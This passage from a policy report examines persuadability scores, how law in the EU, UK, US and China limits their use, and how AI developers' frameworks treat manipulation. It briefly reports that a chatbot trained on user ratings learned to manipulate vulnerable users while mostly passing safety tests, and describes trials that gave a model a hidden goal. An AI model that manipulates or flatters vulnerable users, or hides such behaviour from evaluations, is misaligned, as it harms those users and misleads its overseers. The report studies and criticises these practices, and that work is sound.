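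The same rules limit what providers may do with that knowledge. The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) that providers may not aim to control users' psychology, encourage dependence or replace their social lives. They also may not produce content that flatters users excessively or damages their real relationships. Platforms must prevent misuse of user information. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes a separate ban on simulated partners and relatives for children.

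The rules apply only to services that offer sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education, so a shopping chatbot could learn which users give in most easily without being subject to them.

Two early US state laws have a similar scope but require less. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis protocol, and lets people harmed by a breach sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Neither law requires companies to measure dependence in general, and both exclude ordinary customer-service bots.

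Britain's Gambling Commission combines detection and restraint most directly, by requiring online betting companies to monitor customers for signs of harm and stop marketing to those who show strong signs. Since February 2025, the companies have also had to check public records for financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's net deposits exceed £150 in 30 days. These checks did not exist when RTM was gambling, and they would still miss someone who is running out of money but has no court judgment or insolvency on record.

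UK consumer law defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act does. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, people can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age, health or credulity. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for unfair practices without going to court.

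### A score used to sell

Suppose a lender in the EU scores its users by how much an offer would raise their chance of taking out a loan, and sends the offer to the highest scorers. If the loan is fair and the score uses only past dealings with the lender, this is ordinary marketing. Users can object to the profiling, but neither ban in the AI Act applies.

At the other extreme, the lender uses AI to advertise predatory loans to people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. The Commission gives a nearly identical example of a practice that Article 5(1)(b) forbids.

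A harder case is one where the model might rank heavily indebted people first because they respond most, though nobody at the lender chose to target them. The Commission writes that accidental bias against poor people is not automatically exploitation, but becomes exploitation if the lender knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and fails to correct it. Checking who is at the top of the list could therefore expose the lender to liability. But failing to check is not a complete defence, since authorities also consider what harm a company could reasonably have foreseen.

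### The same score used to warn

If the lender uses the list to warn people about the cost of borrowing, the AI Act doesn't ban this, because the warning neither exploits anyone nor causes significant harm. The Commission explicitly accepts that a bank may use a client's age or economic situation to protect them, if it follows the other relevant laws.

The GDPR applies even if the lender means well. Making the list is still profiling, and using health data requires an exception. If a computer alone refuses someone a loan because of the score, that person can usually demand a human review. The lender also may not take data it collected to protect people and reuse them for an incompatible purpose. Moving the list from the safety team to the sales team would probably break this rule, even if the list itself stayed the same.

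Passing the list on could also break Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, which bans scores based on behaviour or predicted personality that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. If the lender marked people as easily persuaded and a landlord then used the label to reject tenants, the ban would probably apply.

### Targeting without a score

Williams and Carroll's chatbot learned from ratings whom to manipulate, without any list of vulnerable users. The AI Act's ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) can apply without such a list. The Commission states that it can cover a system that manipulates people without anyone intending it, and names training on human feedback as one way this can happen. If such a chatbot were on the market and encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs, the ban would very likely cover it.

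It is much less clear whether the law forbids flattery that slowly makes people dependent. An authority would have to show that the harm was significant and that the chatbot probably caused it. The Commission also excludes "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took appropriate preventive measures. To show that it had, a developer could point to standard safety tests, which the manipulative chatbots in the experiment mostly passed.

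Other EU laws fit this case poorly. The DSA's limits apply to adverts on online platforms, and a chatbot's advice is usually not an advert. The GDPR gives people a right to see their data, but the developer would have no score to show them. The Digital Fairness Act would ban manipulative online interfaces in general, and the ban might cover what a chatbot writes. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the Act would protect people who deal with AI agents.

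### Enforcement so far

Data-protection authorities have the longest record of enforcement. In October 2024 Ireland's regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing its members' behaviour and targeting adverts at them without a valid legal basis. The regulator did not have to show that any advert had persuaded or harmed anyone, so such cases are easier to win than cases about manipulation.

The DSA has changed some practices without a fine. In June 2024, after questions from the Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target members by the groups they had joined, since a group can reveal someone's religion or politics. Google and Meta responded more drastically to the law on political adverts. They stopped selling such adverts in the EU in autumn 2025, calling the new rules unworkable. That ended the targeting of political adverts on their platforms, but it also left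 small parties with one less way to reach voters.

In the United States, prosecutors used ordinary fraud law against Epsilon. The newer cases concern chatbots. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight state attorneys general sued in October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

The AI Act's bans on harmful influence have had little visible use. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained powers in August 2026 to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The first enforcement test, reported two months later in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), did not concern the exploitation of vulnerable users.

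Newer bans in the same article may be easier to enforce. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also forbidden AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An authority can establish a breach from the image and the lack of consent. To enforce the bans on manipulation and exploitation, it has to show what a system probably made people do and how badly that hurt them, and the company usually holds the data that could prove this.

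## Deciding whether to make, keep or share the estimates

The law forbids some uses of persuadability scores but mostly leaves companies to decide whether to make them. Suppose a company's chatbot advises millions of people, and its safety team wants to score users by how easily the chatbot sways them. The team can work through five questions in order, and stop as soon as an answer rules the score out:

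1. Does the task need a score for each person?
2. Who could misuse the score?
3. What would it add to what those people already have?
4. Can the company confine its use?
5. Who answers for it if it causes harm?

### Does the task need a score for each person?

The team needs only group-level results to find out whether its chatbot manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro this way. In one version of their trial, they told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it a hidden goal without that instruction. The model used more of the techniques in the first version, but often had no significantly greater effect on what people believed or did. The trial measured the model's behaviour and its effects without scoring any participant's persuadability.

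A group study keeps most of the scientific value. It gives the average effect, and with enough participants it can show whether the effect varies between people and which kinds of people respond most. Analysts may have to score the participants, but they can delete the names, the scores and the model once they have the results.

Averages can hide harm to a small group, though. If the chatbot harmed 30% of the most vulnerable 2% of users and nobody else, the overall rate would be 0.6%, or 6 people in a trial of 1,000. The team could look for such harm without scoring real customers, by writing test conversations in the voice of a vulnerable user.

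Scoring individuals can help protect them, because nobody can reduce a harm they don't know about. A bank can't phone every customer, and Sky Betting could not have learned from an average that RTM was gambling all the money he could get. But a persuadability score doesn't estimate who is in danger or whom a phone call would help, so most protective projects should estimate one of those instead.

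The exception is when the influence is itself the harm, as when a chatbot talks people into false beliefs. The users it sways most are then among those who most need protection. But the team can't ethically test harmful falsehoods on its customers, so it would have to estimate who those users are from responses to harmless messages, and a score for one message may not hold for another.

### Who could misuse it?

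The company itself is the most obvious candidate to misuse the estimates, because it has the score, the users' attention and something to sell. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) discusses the leaked Facebook document about teenagers' moods. Facebook did not deny that its insights could help someone influence vulnerable teenagers, which left many people wondering whether only company policy prevented this.

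Policies change when revenue falls or a new owner arrives. IMD's *The ethics of digital persuasion* (2025) recommends Apple's "Evil Steve" test for handling customer data. Staff can imagine a malicious head of the company and consider what he could do with the data.

The score can also do harm when nobody steals it or intends harm. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that builds a model of Diego, a patient with depression, to predict how he would respond to different treatments. An insurer later uses the same model to estimate whether he will keep to his treatment. Diego may also tell his therapist that involving his family would hurt him, while the model predicts it would help. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that rules should apply to the model itself, because the harm can begin as soon as people trust its predictions about him, before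 anyone makes a decision.

A clinic can mistake a model of "patients like Diego" for knowledge of Diego himself. Persuadability scores carry the same risk because they describe the average response of people with similar records.

Kaptein and Eckles pointed out in 2010 that a profile of which appeals work on someone is useful for almost any goal, while a profile of their taste in music is useful for recommending music and little else. If a bookshop learns that a customer trusts experts, a lender could use the same profile to sell her a loan. Kaptein and Eckles also warned that such systems can work without telling people about the profiling, and generally work less well when people are told.

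In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein tested an online sales system that built such profiles, and it brought in more revenue than a version without them. That doesn't show that the profiles would work for another seller. Even if a profile didn't work, a lender that trusted it could treat the customer badly. Kim, Barasz and John argue in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* that explaining how an advert used people's data backfires when it reveals a practice they find unacceptable. In the bookshop trial, however, warnings and labels made no clear difference to what people chose. Disclosure is therefore an unreliable protection, but a team that would be embarrassed to tell users about a score has good reason not to make it.

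These risks make a strong case for refusing to score individual users. A company that never makes the list can't leak it, sell it or repurpose it. But refusing doesn't stop a chatbot from learning during training to manipulate vulnerable users, and it can give a company an excuse not to look for harm. A company that refuses to score individuals should still run the group tests.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

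Trying to influence someone is not in itself misuse. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The person isn't aware of how they are being influenced and couldn't easily find out. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons the person can weigh, and coercion openly removes the alternatives.

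The login message is persuasion on this definition because it openly gives a reason to switch, even though its recipients don't know why the company chose them. A lender that times a loan advert for the hour when a customer is most desperate is probably manipulating them. Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, so the lender could wrong the customer even if the loan were fair.

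Their definition can also cover well-meant influence. They consider it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates customers by putting healthy food at eye level, though the benefit may justify it. A safety team would need the same kind of justification to secretly change how the chatbot speaks to easily swayed users, but not to give an open warning.

In *Is it getting too personal?*, Holmen (2023) rejects the idea that personalised adverts threaten autonomy more than generic ones. If he is right, banning persuadability scores would not stop generic adverts that exploit a common weakness, such as the fear of missing a bargain. But advertisers could use scores to aim an advert at the people it would hurt most, which is a reason for caution even if those people's autonomy is no more at risk than anyone else's.

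Natali Helberger and colleagues argue that everyone is vulnerable online, not just a few people, because a seller that designs the shop, watches the customers and adjusts its approach has an advantage over all of them. Their argument favors changing the design for everyone over listing the vulnerable users. That approach suits a chatbot that flatters all its users, but it helps less with gambling, where the same offer harms some customers far more than others.

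### What would the score add?

Supporters of scoring often argue that manipulators will make their own estimates anyway. How far this is true depends on what data the manipulators can get. Suppose 1% of users are highly vulnerable, and 14% of the people on the company's list are. The list is fourteen times as good as picking people at random, but if a fraudster could use age alone to make a list on which 5% are vulnerable, the company's list would be only about three times as good as his. A score based on private conversations may give him a much larger advantage, because he can't see those conversations himself. The argument therefore supports using widely available information to protect people, but not giving outsiders a better list than they could make themselves.

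A related claim is that errors favour the attacker. With the 14% list, the company would restrict about six people by mistake for each vulnerable person it restricted, yet the list is fourteen times better than chance for someone who wants to exploit them. The arithmetic is right, but an exploiter needs people who respond, and vulnerable people aren't the only ones who do. Suppose 5% of highly vulnerable people respond to a dishonest offer:

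| Share of other people who respond | Responses per 10,000 people chosen at random | Responses per 10,000 people on the list | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 70 | 14 times |
| 0.1% | 15 | 79 | 5 times |
| 1% | 104 | 156 | 1.5 times |

The list is most useful for frauds that almost everyone not on it ignores. It helps much less with an ordinary sales pitch, although the vulnerable people who respond may lose more than others do.

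Errors in a list of vulnerable users matter less to an exploiter than to a company that protects people by restricting them. An exploiter who approaches the wrong person wastes one attempt, and can ignore the vulnerable people the list missed. A company that wrongly closes an account harms that user, and still fails to protect everyone the list missed. This asymmetry is much smaller when the company offers help instead, because the same list is accurate enough for deciding who sees a helpline number.

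Another reply is that AI makes contact so cheap that exploiters don't need lists. Herley's model of scams supports this when each attempt costs almost nothing. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If reaching people remains expensive, a list of those worth reaching keeps much of its value.

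The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mixed evidence on personalisation, with gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and little or no gain in others. These studies tested how to address people, not whom to approach, so a company shouldn't treat them as evidence that its persuadability scores are harmless.

### Can the company confine its use?

A purpose limit sets out what staff may do with the score. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend permissions that cover one purpose and that the person can inspect and withdraw. They also recommend a new review and new consent before the model moves from treatment to insurance. Software can enforce part of a purpose limit by showing the user a warning without revealing the score to staff. But the company can change both the rule and the software.

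Keeping the score from sales and advertising teams removes the temptation to use it to target the most persuadable users. But complete separation would backfire, because a betting company's marketers need to know whom to leave alone. If the safety team gives them a list of customers to exclude, they learn who is vulnerable. If it instead removes those customers from the marketers' own list, they can compare the two versions to see who is missing. It would be better for the safety team's system to send the marketing emails and report only totals, though senior managers who oversee both teams could still override this arrangement.

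Deleting scores quickly limits how many a thief can steal. If the company scores 10,000 different users a day and deletes each score after a week, a single theft exposes at most 70,000 scores, compared with 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year. The protection is weak if the company keeps the model and the underlying records, because anyone who steals both can recalculate the scores. Quick deletion also makes it harder to notice problems that develop slowly.

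Scoring on the user's own device can keep the result away from the company altogether. The phone calculates the score and shows a warning if necessary. To check how many people it flags, the company can have each phone send the true answer three-quarters of the time and the opposite answer the rest of the time. If phones flag 5.75% of users, 27.9% will report a flag:

0.75 × 5.75% + 0.25 × 94.25% = 27.9%.

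The company can estimate the true share from the 27.9% figure. With a million phones, the random error would usually be less than 0.2 percentage points. Only about 15% of the phones that report a flag have one, so the company learns little about a user from a single report. It would learn more from repeated reports unless the phone sent the same answer each time. The company could also change the system with a software update. A controlling partner who picks up the phone might see the warning.

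Outside auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises about these estimates if they can choose which records to inspect. They should look for lists of persuadable users and also test the chatbot, which may treat vulnerable people differently without storing a score. Any scores the auditors copy could leak from the copies, so they should inspect scores on the company's systems where possible.

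In staged publication, researchers publish their methods and average results first, then let vetted colleagues use the model or detailed data. But even group results are not always safe to publish. If a formula predicts persuadability from age, income and a recent bereavement, anyone who knows those three facts about a named person can score that person. Researchers can distort their data before release, as Criteo did, but that may also prevent others from checking their findings. Vetting can shut out small charities while a large company runs its own trial.

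### Who answers for it?

When a score harms someone, those who made or used it can blame each other. Bonagiri and colleagues give an example in which people may blame Diego's therapist for following the model, while the vendor replies that the therapist made the decision. They recommend deciding beforehand who is responsible, with records of the data and permissions, a way to appeal and a procedure for reporting harm.

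One named executive, whose pay does not depend on sales, should be able to delete a persuadability score. The company should log everyone who looks at a score and every decision that follows. Users should be able to see their scores and refuse scoring without losing the service. Because users have no way to disprove a score, they need the right to have it deleted as well as the right to correct it.

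The chatbot company in the example would do best to run the group study, give every user the resulting fixes, and keep no persuadability scores. To help users in a crisis, it can build a separate classifier that triggers an offer of help without attaching a lasting label to the user.

### How AI companies' safety frameworks treat manipulation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which severe risks the company looks for in new models. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in an early version, but dropped it in April 2025. The company said that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and don't meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing.

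OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but it sets risk tiers only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring can catch a large influence campaign, but only after it has reached people.

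Anthropic also divides its policies between voluntary and legal documents. Its December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework did not list harmful manipulation among the risks, but by July 2026 Anthropic said the framework covered it. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy do not cover harmful manipulation.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its main framework. Under the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe, large-scale harm can reasonably be expected. Google still calls the threshold exploratory. The same version introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework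 v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

The OpenAI and Google frameworks set limits for models, not for the information a company keeps about its users, so a company could follow either one and still keep a list of its most persuadable users. The frameworks also focus on very large harms. OpenAI's examples of severe harm start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the compensation scheme for Epsilon's victims had returned $122 million by 2024.
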